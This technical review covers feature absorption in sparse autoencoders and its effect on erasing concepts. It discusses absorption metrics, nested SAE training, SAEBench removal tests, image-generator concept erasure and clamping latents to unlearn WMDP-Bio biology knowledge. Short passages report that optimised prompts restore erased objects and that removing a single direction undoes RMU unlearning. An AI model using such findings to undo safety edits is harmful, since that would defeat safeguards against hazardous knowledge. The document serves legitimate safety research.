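Chanin and colleagues also proposed a version of the metric that needs no ablation. It asks how much of the stream's extent along the probe direction each latent supplies. SAEBench, the test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, uses this approach, which is faster, works at every layer and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model state the answer. With $a_i$ for a latent's activation, $d_i$ for its decoder direction and $p$ for the probe direction, the score for one token is

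$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

The score is 1 if the main latents are inactive and others supply the whole direction, as on "short". If the parent supplies a fifth of the direction and a child supplies the rest, the score is 0.8, so this version can measure partial absorption. *AbsTopK* (2025) lists the usual settings, which require an absorbing latent to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and to supply at least 40% of the projection.

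The projection metric measures how much of the parent direction would remain in the stream after an edit to the parent, but it doesn't test whether the model uses what remains. This gap received little attention for some time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six other SAEBench measures and advised against using two of them, but left out absorption because that measure diagnoses one specific failure rather than general quality.

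### Capitalisation, where the two metrics disagree

Dvořák applied both metrics to capitalisation, a property that doesn't depend on which letters a word contains. On the projection metric, a single latent other than the main ones dominated on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 53% for spelling and 3% when a random direction replaced the capitalisation direction. The 95% confidence intervals for the 12% and 3% figures, 7.7–19.1% and 1.4–8.1%, barely overlap. On the ablation metric, none of the 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B or the 273 in the larger Gemma 2 9B showed absorption.

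An ablation metric could give zero because the model can't do the task or because the chosen layer is too late. Dvořák tested both explanations. Gemma 2 9B identified capitalised tokens with 91% accuracy, and at the same layer and L0 the ablation metric gave 4.5% for spelling. When Dvořák lowered spelling accuracy to about 90% by using fewer or corrupted examples, the metric still gave 1.7% to 3.5%. If these rates are comparable, 273 capitalised tokens should have produced about five to ten absorbed cases.

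In the controls, absorption measured by ablation rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as first-letter accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection metric stayed near 60%. When a model does a task poorly, a low ablation-based rate may therefore reflect the model's ability more than the SAE's structure.

This is good evidence against assuming that each gap in a parent latent comes from a single narrow latent, but weaker evidence about editing. The ablation metric counts a token only if one latent has a clearly larger effect than the others, so a concept spread over five latents would give zero even if editing the parent removed very little of it. If the candidates are tokens that the main latents miss and the probe detects, as in the original metric, then ablating those main latents would leave all 273 candidates unchanged. The zero would mean only that adding one more latent to the edit wouldn't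 fix any of them.

The result also depends on a single property, because Dvořák's tests of all-capitals and common suffixes used only 9 to 33 tokens each. All the experiments used one family of models and one type of SAE.

### Hedging as another explanation

Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents through feature hedging, the mixing of concepts in an SAE with too few latents. According to Chanin and colleagues, hedging requires only that concepts be correlated, whereas absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one concept implies another. Capitalisation is correlated with names, places and the starts of sentences, but none of them implies it, since people also type "london".

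Absorption also leaves the parent latent's decoder accurate, while hedging distorts both the encoder and the decoder. To detect hedging, the researchers added new latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how much the old decoder directions changed along the new ones. In one test, the new latent represented stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this content represented "rel", an HTML attribute used in stylesheet links and other kinds of link. Absorption would not have changed that latent's decoder.

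Hedging only partly fits the capitalisation case. In its simplest form, hedging involves a concept that has no latent of its own, but capitalisation has latents good enough to serve as main ones. Dvořák offers hedging as a plausible explanation for the zero, and the add-a-latent test would be one way to check it.

The two explanations require different repairs. If a child latent has absorbed the parent direction, the editor can find the child and edit it too. If many latents each carry a little of the concept but mostly represent other things, ablating them all would remove far more than the concept.

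### Absorbing latents that are not subtopics

Calling a latent a "child" suggests that it represents a narrower version of its parent's concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; not the *HiPACE* group) tested this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and about 169,000 tokens from the first-letter task. They treated each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires. Latent A lies below latent B if at least 70% of the tokens that activate A also activate B. Two latents are incomparable if neither lies below the other.

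They called a latent absorbing if, by the projection criterion, it carried a letter's direction in place of the parent on at least three test tokens. They found 7,067 absorbing latents. None lay below its parent, and 99.99% were incomparable with their parents.

Absorption helps explain that figure. An absorbing latent fires where the parent latent doesn't, so one that absorbs fully can't share 70% of its tokens with the parent, even if its concept is a perfect subtopic. Latent 1085 would fail this test against latent 6510, although every "short" starts with S. It is more informative to compare the absorbing latents with the letter itself, and Zhang and colleagues found that about half of these latents' tokens didn't start with the letter.

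For example, in a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the parent latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of them, and latent 2108 alone absorbed 306. Latent 2108 fires on 4,379 tokens, only 56% of which start with S. The rest contain "st" later in the token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController", so the latent appears to represent the letter sequence "st" anywhere in a token. This concept overlaps with "starts with S", but neither is a subset of the other.

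Most other absorbing latents represent words or word stems, often with translations. One fires on "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", so not all of its tokens start with H. These latents cast some doubt on the toy model's prediction that absorption is weaker when the child can occur without the parent, but they don't refute it, because Zhang and colleagues counted each token once, regardless of how common it was. In the text used to train the SAE, "home" may be so much more common than "zuhause" that the latent nearly always fires on a word that starts with H.

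Absorption was also spread across many latents. A typical absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the tokens its parent missed. In a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. In the wider TopK SAEs with an L0 of 80 or less, a letter's absorbing latents together accounted for 50–71% of the parent's misses.

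Many of the remaining misses had no substitute latent. Across all 36 SAEs, only 19% of the tokens missed by a letter's best broad latent were absorbed. The broad latent for B often missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". Of 84 that it missed and the probe classified correctly, other latents had absorbed only one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model represents the first letter of these words weakly. When a broad latent doesn't fire, that is therefore poor evidence of absorption until someone has checked which other latents fired.

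### Why the parent stays silent

In the toy model, the parent latent doesn't fire because its encoder points away from the child's direction. In the TopK SAEs, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the parent's encoder had usually detected the letter, but other latents had stronger outputs and were selected instead. They looked at tokens on which a child latent fired and the parent didn't, and measured the parent's encoder output before the SAE selects the strongest latents. At an L0 of 20, this output was positive on 85–96% of the tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent.

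In SAEs with an L0 of 80 or more, the parent latent's median rank on these tokens was between 500 and 2,900, so low that ablating a few competitors wouldn't bring it back. But an editor could perhaps clamp the parent whenever its encoder output passes a threshold, even if it doesn't fire, and so reach many absorbed cases without listing any child latents. Zhang and colleagues measured only the encoder outputs, not the effect of such an edit. The threshold would need to be chosen carefully because unrelated latents also have positive outputs on some tokens.

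In SAEs with a ReLU encoder, a latent is silent when its value before the ReLU is zero or less. Even in these SAEs, the parent latent ranked among the top 0.3–3% of latents on these tokens, so a lower threshold might still separate those tokens from unrelated text.

Another option is to choose an SAE with a higher L0. The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' averages over the 26 letters for three TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents. The table counts a latent as a child if at least half of its tokens are in the letter.

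| | L0 of 40 | L0 of 160 | L0 of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter's tokens on which only a child fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the parent fires when a child does | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Parent's tokens that start with the letter | 80% | 42% | 16% |

Raising L0 from 40 to 160 closes most of the gap, but more than half of the tokens that then activate the parent don't start with the letter, and an active-only clamp would change those too. At an L0 of 640, the parent fires on at least half of the tokens starting with each of about nine letters, so the clamp would be almost as indiscriminate as an unconditional one.

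### Listing the children of a harm latent

The spelling results suggest that it would be hard to counter absorption by editing a parent along with all of its children, because the list of children would be long and incomplete. For a latent that represents harm in general, the editor might search for latents with labels such as "nerve agents" and "bomb-making". If harm resembled a letter in the 65,000-latent SAE, the best 26 children would cover half of the absorbed cases, or between a quarter and about a third of all the cases the parent missed.

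Labels would also be an unreliable way to find the absorbing latents. The label "home, in several languages" does not suggest that the latent matters for the letter H. For harm, the absorbing latents might represent a laboratory technique, a common solvent or a kind of shipping permit. They would fire mostly on harmless text but carry some of the harm direction when the context is dangerous, so ablating them would damage harmless answers. Searching for latents that fire only where the harm latent fires would not help either, because absorbing latents fire where it does not.

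A search based on labelled examples works better. Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens of each letter on which a child fired and no parent did. Across TopK SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based absorption rate, so an editor with good labels could find many of the children without a probe. First-letter labels need no manual work, but people have to write or check labels for harm, and they usually label whole passages, while absorption happens at single tokens. An editor with enough labelled examples to find the children could also use them to train a probe and remove its direction instead. The ablation of latent 1085 suggests that the probe direction is what matters for spelling.

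It is unclear how far these numbers apply outside spelling. Every word has a first letter, so a letter latent competes with latents for thousands of different words, while a harm latent may compete with far fewer. Capitalisation, the only well-tested property outside spelling, showed no single-latent absorption on the ablation metric. The closest thing to a topic hierarchy in Zhang and colleagues' data is a set of word lists within broader groups, such as weekdays and months within "time". The latents for the list and its group were incomparable in 60% of these pairs, against 13% when a random sample of the group's words replaced the list. This suggests that topic hierarchies in an SAE also differ from the ones people would draw, but it doesn't measure absorption.

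Spelling also differs from hazardous knowledge because its parent direction, "starts with S", is the answer to the question in the prompt, so removing the direction removes the answer. A model could completely lose the "dangerous biology" direction, in the parent latent and in every child, and still recall which protein a virus uses to enter a cell, because that direction is not the answer to any question about a pathogen.

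## Comparisons across autoencoders: does less absorption mean more complete removal?

If absorption is a main cause of incomplete removal, editing the same number of latents should remove a concept more fully in an SAE with less absorption. Researchers can test this without tracing individual words by training many SAEs on the same activations and comparing each one's absorption with how much of a concept an edit removes. The prediction is more certain for zero ablation than for a strong active-only clamp, which can overcome partial absorption.

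Two SAEs that differ in absorption usually differ in other ways too, such as how finely they split concepts and how much they leave in the error term. If removal is more complete in one SAE than in the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

### SAEBench and its removal tests

The largest comparison comes from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, including basic ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and the nested Matryoshka design. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 between 20 and 640. They were trained on activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, all using the same text in the same order.

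SAEBench has two removal tests based on zero ablation, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had developed earlier. Spurious correlation removal tests whether ablating a few latents can correct a biased classifier. One version uses short professional biographies:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns to rely partly on gender.
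2. Train a second classifier to recognise gender, and use it to rank the SAE's latents.
3. Zero-ablate the highest-ranked latents, 20 of them in the main results.
4. Test the first classifier on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

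Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If these accuracies were 65%, 80% and 95%, the score would be 0.5.

The other test, targeted probe perturbation, doesn't need a biased dataset. It uses related classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, with one classifier for each. The researchers ablate the latents for one class and measure how much each classifier's accuracy falls. The score is the fall for the target class minus the average fall for the others. If ablating the dentist latents lowered the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by an average of 3, the score would be 0.17.

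Karvonen and colleagues consider zero ablation a stricter test than steering, because steering a few important latents can change behaviour while most of a concept remains. An edit to a partially absorbed latent could therefore pass a test based on strong clamps without revealing the absorption.

Neither test edits only the parent latent. The 2024 paper ranks latents by

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot p)\,(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-})$$

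where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $p$ is the classifier's direction, and the bracket is the latent's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. A latent for the name "Mary" that had absorbed the "female" direction would therefore count towards gender, even though its label is only a name. But a latent for a rare name has a low average activation and would probably miss the top 20. Absorption should lower scores mainly when many minor latents share the concept, as they did for first letters.

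Both tests also measure only what a linear classifier can still decode from the activations at the SAE's layer. Neither runs the rest of the model to check whether its behaviour changes.

### Wider autoencoders

As Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents, absorption got worse in every design except the nested one, where it rose only slightly. Spurious correlation removal with 20 ablated latents also got worse in most designs. This matches the prediction, but it could also simply be because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide SAE than of a narrow one. They therefore repeated the comparison with between 5 and 500 ablated latents, and report that designs without nesting still generally did worse at the larger width.

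ReLU SAEs were an exception. Between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, their absorption increased, but their correlation-removal scores improved. Those scores were still the lowest of any design.

Chanin later ran the same test on two of the public Gemma Scope SAEs, both at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Latents ablated | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
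|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The narrower SAE did much better when few latents were ablated, but its lead had disappeared by 100 ablated latents, as one would expect if the wider SAE spreads gender over more latents. The result doesn't show whether absorption or ordinary feature splitting caused the spreading, since both would produce the same pattern. Karvonen and colleagues mention both as possible causes.

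As L0 rises, absorption falls and targeted probe perturbation improves, with the best results at an L0 above 400. Spurious correlation removal works best at moderate L0, possibly because latents in high-L0 SAEs fire on a lot of unrelated text, as the letter latents did, so ablating them removes information about professions along with gender.

### Nested training

The clearest support for the prediction comes from a design meant to reduce absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose latents have a fixed order. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation as well as they could on their own. The first 6,144 had to do the same, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Apart from a term that keeps latents from going permanently unused,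 the loss adds up the five reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

In an ordinary SAE, a broad latent can fail to fire on a case without increasing the loss if a narrow latent writes the broad direction instead. With nested training, the narrow latent may come later in the order, so the smaller reconstructions don't include it. If the broad latent didn't fire, those reconstructions would lack the broad direction and the loss would rise, so training favors keeping it active. Absorption is still possible between two latents in the same group, since every reconstruction that includes one includes the other.

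Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". An SAE with 1,000 latents had a similar latent, but it didn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", because separate latents had absorbed those names. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its female-words latent still fired on them. Zero-ablating the broad latent in the 1,000-latent SAE would leave "Lily" unchanged, although the researchers compared only where the latents fired and didn't test the ablation.

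On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05 in a nested SAE and 0.49 in an ordinary batch TopK SAE with the same activation function. The nested SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train.

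The nested SAEs also scored higher than all six other designs on both removal tests. Karvonen and colleagues report that nested SAEs lead by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. The two papers share authors, SAEs and tests, so neither independently confirms the other. Nested SAEs were the only design whose scores on the removal tests generally improved with width.

This comparison is better evidence than a comparison of widths because it holds the text, width and sparsity constant and changes mainly the loss. But the drop from three latents per letter to one shows that nesting reduces splitting as well as absorption, and both reductions help when the number of latents to ablate is fixed. The result therefore supports the general claim that a concept is easier to remove when few latents carry it, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reduced absorption.

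Above an L0 of 200, nested SAEs were often no better than the others, and their advantage in spurious correlation removal disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work well.

### Unlearning scores that don't follow absorption

In SAEBench, the ReLU SAEs had more absorption than every other design and did worse on both zero-ablation tests. They did about as well as the rest on the unlearning test, which uses Farrell and colleagues' active-only clamp on WMDP-Bio questions.

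If absorption were the main obstacle to removing biology knowledge, the design with the most absorption should have removed the least. There are at least three ways to explain why it didn't:

- **The clamp may compensate.** The test clamps 10 or 20 latents to values between −25 and −200, and keeps the best of 16 settings that leave accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%. Clamps that strong could outweigh partial absorption.
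- **Absorption of letters may say little about biology.** The benchmark measures absorption only on spelling, and an SAE could have large gaps in its letter latents and small ones in its biology latents.
- **The test may be too coarse to show a difference.** Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the available unlearning test sets, so the comparison rests on a single subject.

The first explanation would mean that absorption occurs but does not interfere with this kind of edit, and the second that little absorption occurs. Recording whether the clamped latents fired on the questions the model still answered correctly would help distinguish the two explanations, but SAEBench reports only accuracy.

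The choice of layer mattered more than the autoencoder's design. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, unlearning scores were close to zero at the last layer tested (layer 19 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 in Gemma 2 9B), whatever the width. First-letter absorption had shown no clear pattern across layers, so it is unlikely to explain why edits at late layers fail.

### An audit of the removal tests

Chanin's May 2026 audit advised against two SAEBench measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which are the same tests that favour nested SAEs. The audit checked whether each measure gives repeatable scores, whether scores improve as an SAE trains, and whether SAEs known to be better score higher.

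Targeted probe perturbation scores were poorly repeatable. With ten ablated latents, one SAE's score averaged 0.025 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.010. With 50, the average was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for us to distinguish them reliably from a single run of each. Spurious correlation removal scores were more repeatable, averaging 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008 for ten latents.

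With 500 ablated latents, scores on both tests fell as training went on. With only ten, spurious correlation removal scores also fell in two of the four SAEs, both of them ordinary batch TopK. However, the 2024 paper had reported that scores on both tests rise during training. The two findings may be compatible, because SAEs in the 2024 experiments reached about 85% of their final correlation-removal score within the first 20 million tokens, whereas Chanin measured the trend only after 100 million.

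To find out whether better SAEs score higher, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He also built a perfect SAE by hand, with latents that exactly matched the 4,096 most common directions. When he ablated ten latents, the perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the trained ones. Among the trained SAEs, the correlation between this score and how well the latents matched the true directions was +0.65 with ten latents ablated and −0.64 with 500. For targeted probe perturbation with ten latents ablated, the correlation was about zero.

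The perfect SAE probably ranks low because the test ablates a fixed number of latents. If one latent carries all of gender, the other nine ablated latents must carry something else, and removing them can damage the classifier. A low score can therefore mean either that too much of the unwanted concept remained or that the ablation removed too much else. Targeted probe perturbation mixes the same two effects by subtracting one drop in accuracy from another.

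This weakens the case for nested SAEs but doesn't overturn it. Chanin asked whether the tests identify SAEs with the right latents, not how much an ablation removes, and an SAE with the wrong latents might still remove gender well. The 30–40% lead is also larger than the run-to-run noise in spurious correlation removal. But the published scores don't show whether nested SAEs removed more of the unwanted concept or did less damage to the wanted one, and only the first would support the prediction. Measuring the gender classifier's accuracy after the ablation would show directly whether they removed more.

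Chanin didn't audit the unlearning test, because it needs chat models while the other measures use base models. The result for ReLU SAEs is therefore no better established than the results it seems to contradict.

### Latents that drop out when a description gets longer

Nested training may also leave many latents as unstable as before. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents fired on a noun such as "shovel" in a short sentence, then added adjectives to make phrases such as "yellow shovel". Across 200 such sequences, between 20% and 60% of the latents that had fired on the plain noun typically stopped firing on it once adjectives were added, even though the phrase still named the same kind of object. The share rose with each adjective and was often higher in deeper layers.

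Absorption could produce this effect if a latent for a more specific phrase replaced a general one. But the trends were broadly similar in the SAEs with nested training (those for the Gemma 3 models) and the SAEs without it (those for GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B). Bolik and colleagues conclude that absorption doesn't fully explain the effect.

Their comparison is less controlled than the one by Bussmann and colleagues, because no two SAEs differed only in nesting. Each family of SAEs was trained on a different language model, and some designs keep a fixed number of latents active, so a new latent can fire only if another stops. The count also includes every latent that fired on the noun, whether or not it represented the object. For example, a latent for a word directly after "a" should stop firing on "shovel" when "a shovel" becomes "a yellow shovel".

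An editor may care less about why a latent fails to fire than about the failure itself. Someone who picks latents from plain mentions of a pathogen and clamps them where they fire could miss longer descriptions of the same pathogen, even with a nested SAE. However, many of the latents that failed to fire were close to firing. Among lost latents in Gemma 3 270M that had been active on the phrase at some earlier layer, Bolik and colleagues found that about 80% had encoder outputs near the firing threshold on the noun itself, and few had strongly negative outputs. This resembles the spelling result, in which the parent's encoder had usually detected the letter, and is some further reason to try edits with a lower threshold.

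### Erasing objects from generated images

Image generators offer another test of whether concentrating a concept in one latent makes removal more complete. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps, guided by a text prompt. Researchers can apply an SAE to the model's activations at each patch of the picture and suppress the latents for an object such as a horse. They can then easily check whether the horse is still there with a separate image classifier.

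SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) does this with an ordinary SAE. Because several latents may respond to one object, it searches up to 30 sets of latents at seven strengths, or up to 210 combinations per object. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns one latent to each concept. It starts with a trained SAE, finds the latent that best matches each object or style, and continues training with an added loss that is high when the assigned latent responds weakly to its concept. This loss acts directly on sensitivity, which an absorbed parent latent lacks.

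Both methods suppress a latent only at patches where its activation is above its average, so any patch that the latent misses goes unedited. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 artistic styles, they compared as follows:

| Measure | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Images in which the classifier no longer recognises the target object | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| Images in which it still recognises other objects | 85.6% | 91.4% |
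| Images in which it still recognises the style | 74.1% | 88.5% |
| Removal accuracy after erasing nine objects in turn | 64% | 92.4% |

With one latent per object, SAEmnesia removed more of what it targeted and damaged less of everything else. Unlike the SAEBench scores, these figures separate complete removal from collateral damage. SAEmnesia also held up better than SAeUron against prompts optimised to bring an erased object back. Under one such attack, its removal accuracy fell from 97.6% to 57.5%, while SAeUron's fell from 83.7% to 34.2%. Cassano and colleagues didn't report whether the assigned latent fired on the images where the object returned, so the attack may have found inputs that the latent misses, or it may have overcome the edit even though the latent fired.

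The paper calls the problem it solves feature splitting and doesn't measure absorption. The extra training used labels for exactly the concepts that the test later removed, and it added a loss term to discourage object latents and style latents from firing together. The comparison is therefore good evidence that gathering a concept into one reliable latent helps, but it can't show how much of SAeUron's shortfall came from absorbed cases.

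Several of the same researchers have since argued, in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, June 2026), that the edit itself causes much of the problem. They found that SAE latents locate objects well, but that suppressing an object through them pushes the activations outside the range the image model normally produces. Both SAeUron and SAEmnesia left severe visual artifacts at strong settings and failed to erase the object fully at weak ones. Both methods also replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the error term that researchers usually add back when editing language models, so the distortion may be smaller in a language model.

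Their alternative uses the latents only to detect where the object appears. When a latent for the object fires above its average on a patch, the method replaces that patch's activation with one from another patch of the same image where no such latent fires above its average. Every activation then comes from the image model itself, and there is no intervention strength to tune. The method's highest average of removal and retention scores on UnlearnCanvas was 95.33%, compared with 91.51% for SAEmnesia.

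Neither method detects a patch where the latents don't fire, so better results with the same kind of detector suggest that gaps in firing weren't the only limit on earlier edits. However, the new method can also replace patches next to the detected ones, which would cover some of the gaps.

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, also avoid editing latents while the model runs. They suppress the relevant latents on a small set of prompts, record what one block of the image model would then produce, and fine-tune the block to produce it without the SAE. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, this raised the rate of successful forgetting by an average of 36.34 percentage points over the best existing method they tested. The fine-tuned block no longer depends on a latent firing, but any case the latents missed would have gone into the training examples uncorrected.

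## Removing hazardous knowledge by clamping latents when they fire

Much of the work on removing hazardous knowledge with SAEs builds on an experiment by Farrell and colleagues, who applied the active-only clamp to WMDP-Bio questions. The clamp removed some of the model's knowledge, while setting a latent to zero had no noticeable effect. Absorption could contribute to both results. If the chosen latents never fired on a question, the clamp would not have changed the model's answer. Where a latent did fire, setting it to zero could still have failed to remove the knowledge because other latents carried part of the same direction.

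### Models, questions and latents

Farrell and colleagues used the chat versions of two small Google models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2B, they trained an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 20 on layer 9 of 18. They chose this layer with activation patching, a method that copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones affect the answer. For Gemma 2 2B, they used a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width at layer 3, with an L0 of about 59.

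Gemma 2B answers 44% of the 1,273 questions correctly, but some of those answers are probably lucky guesses. The researchers therefore kept only the questions that the model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which left 172. The paper gives the number for Gemma 2 2B as 1,522, which is a misprint because the whole test has only 1,273 questions. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) applied the same filter to that model in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* and kept 522 questions.

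Passing the filter doesn't prove that a model knows the biology. Gemma 2B answered 39 of its 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders even when the prompt left out the question. It may have relied on cues such as length, since the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, or on options such as "All of the above", which are usually correct. An edit that removed every relevant fact could therefore leave up to 23% of the 172 answers unchanged.

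To choose latents, Farrell and colleagues compared how often each one fired on text related to biological weapons and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded latents that fired on more than a set share of Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they fired on the weapons-related text. This ranking would probably miss a latent that had absorbed the broad concept on one narrow subject, because such a latent fires rarely. The Wikipedia filter could also discard an absorbing latent that often fires outside the broad concept, as many of those for spelling do.

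On Gemma 2B, they also tried choosing latents by attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributes to the correct option's lead over the wrong ones. The estimate is the latent's activation multiplied by how sensitive the lead is to a small change along the latent's decoder direction. For each question, they clamped the 20 latents with the highest estimates to −20 and checked whether the answer changed. They then dropped latents that caused too many errors on unrelated questions. Attribution could find a child latent that has absorbed the concept, because it ranks every latent active on a question, even those that rarely fire elsewhere. The latents it chose had slightly fewer side effects than those chosen by firing rate.

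### One latent on one question

Latent 9163 in the Gemma 2B SAE responds to text about evolution, such as natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 on 176,000 tokens of WMDP-Bio text, compared with 2.6 on the same amount of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues tested it on question 841, which concerns antibiotic resistance in bats. The latent fired mainly on the words of the correct option. They then clamped it to a range of values:

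| Latent 9163 clamped to | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the model gives the correct option a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost none |
| −10 to −15 | The correct option starts to lose probability to one wrong option |
| −18 to −20 | The wrong option reaches a probability above 0.99 |
| Below −20 | Little further change, but the loss on web text grows |

Side effects were small for clamp values down to about −20. The model predicted web text almost as well as before, and its accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions didn't fall at any value down to −30. The researchers repeated the test with randomly chosen latents that also fired on the prompt. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but did much more damage elsewhere.

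When Farrell and colleagues rearranged the options, the edit worked in 19 of the 24 orders. For other latents and questions, it worked in between 2 and 24. The model was still right in the other five orders, but that isn't necessarily a sign of remaining knowledge, because a model that guessed or always chose the same letter would be right in about six. On the original question, though, the edited model did not seem to be guessing, because it was almost certain of a wrong option. Farrell and colleagues point out that an edit may destroy information or replace it with something false, and that it isn't clear which is easier or more desirable.

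Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective in general, but they cite evidence from only this latent on this question. They later narrowed their claim about clamping. Their abstract for a 2024 workshop said that individual latents could be used to remove biology-related knowledge, while the revised abstract refers only to a subset of WMDP-Bio questions.

A course project, *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, gives weak evidence that zero ablation can work. Zero-ablating any one of three latents related to Harry Potter in Gemma 2 2B cut a score for the model's familiarity with the books by about 95%. However, the model's loss on web text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, also rose from 2.44 to between 2.77 and 2.93. The familiarity score fell by almost the same amount for all three latents, although they came from layers 3, 20 and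 25, which suggests a common cause. That cause may be the SAE itself, since Farrell and colleagues found that replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.86 before they edited any latent. The project did not check this by running the model with the SAE in place and nothing ablated.

### Clamping 10, 20 and 50 latents

To compare clamping with RMU, Farrell and colleagues clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 latents in the layer 3 SAE for Gemma 2 2B to values from −1 to −100. Clamping 10 latents appeared to work best, because it raised the loss on web text less than clamping 20 or 50 did. The number of latents made no clear difference to the trade-off between WMDP-Bio and MMLU accuracy.

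Adding latents beyond the first ten did not clearly help. This is some evidence that gaps in coverage were not the main obstacle, because each new latent could have fired on questions that the first ten missed. The evidence is weak because the extra latents came from the same firing-rate ranking, which probably leaves out many absorbing latents.

RMU and clamping removed similar amounts of knowledge. Clamping caused more errors on unrelated MMLU questions but raised loss on web text less than RMU did. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) replicated the comparison before developing modified clamps. It isn't clear that RMU removes knowledge in the ordinary sense either, since Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of questions after RMU, up from 25%.

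Muhamed and colleagues later ran both methods on their 522 questions and reported the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy each reached while keeping at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. Farrell and colleagues' clamp lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 100% to 59%, and RMU lowered it to 50%.

### A control with random directions

An active-only clamp might work simply because it adds a large vector that disrupts the model whenever dangerous biology comes up. The encoder would then serve as a detector, and the decoder direction would hardly matter. Farrell and colleagues had reason to suspect this because Arditi and Chughtai (2024) had found that removing a single direction from the activations of an RMU-edited model restored a significant part of the lost knowledge.

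To test the idea, they kept the encoders of the selected latents but paired each with the decoder direction of a random latent. On Gemma 2 2B, the random directions removed much less knowledge and raised the loss more, so the latents' own directions mattered. On Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the original ones. The two tests used different SAEs, different layers and different ways of choosing latents (firing rates for Gemma 2 2B and attribution for Gemma 2B), so the difference in results may not come from the models.

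These results affect how much absorption could matter. If the edit depends on a latent's own direction, other latents that carry the same direction can weaken the edit. If any large vector would work, how much of that direction other latents carry hardly matters, and absorption protects a question from the edit mainly by keeping the selected latents from firing on it.

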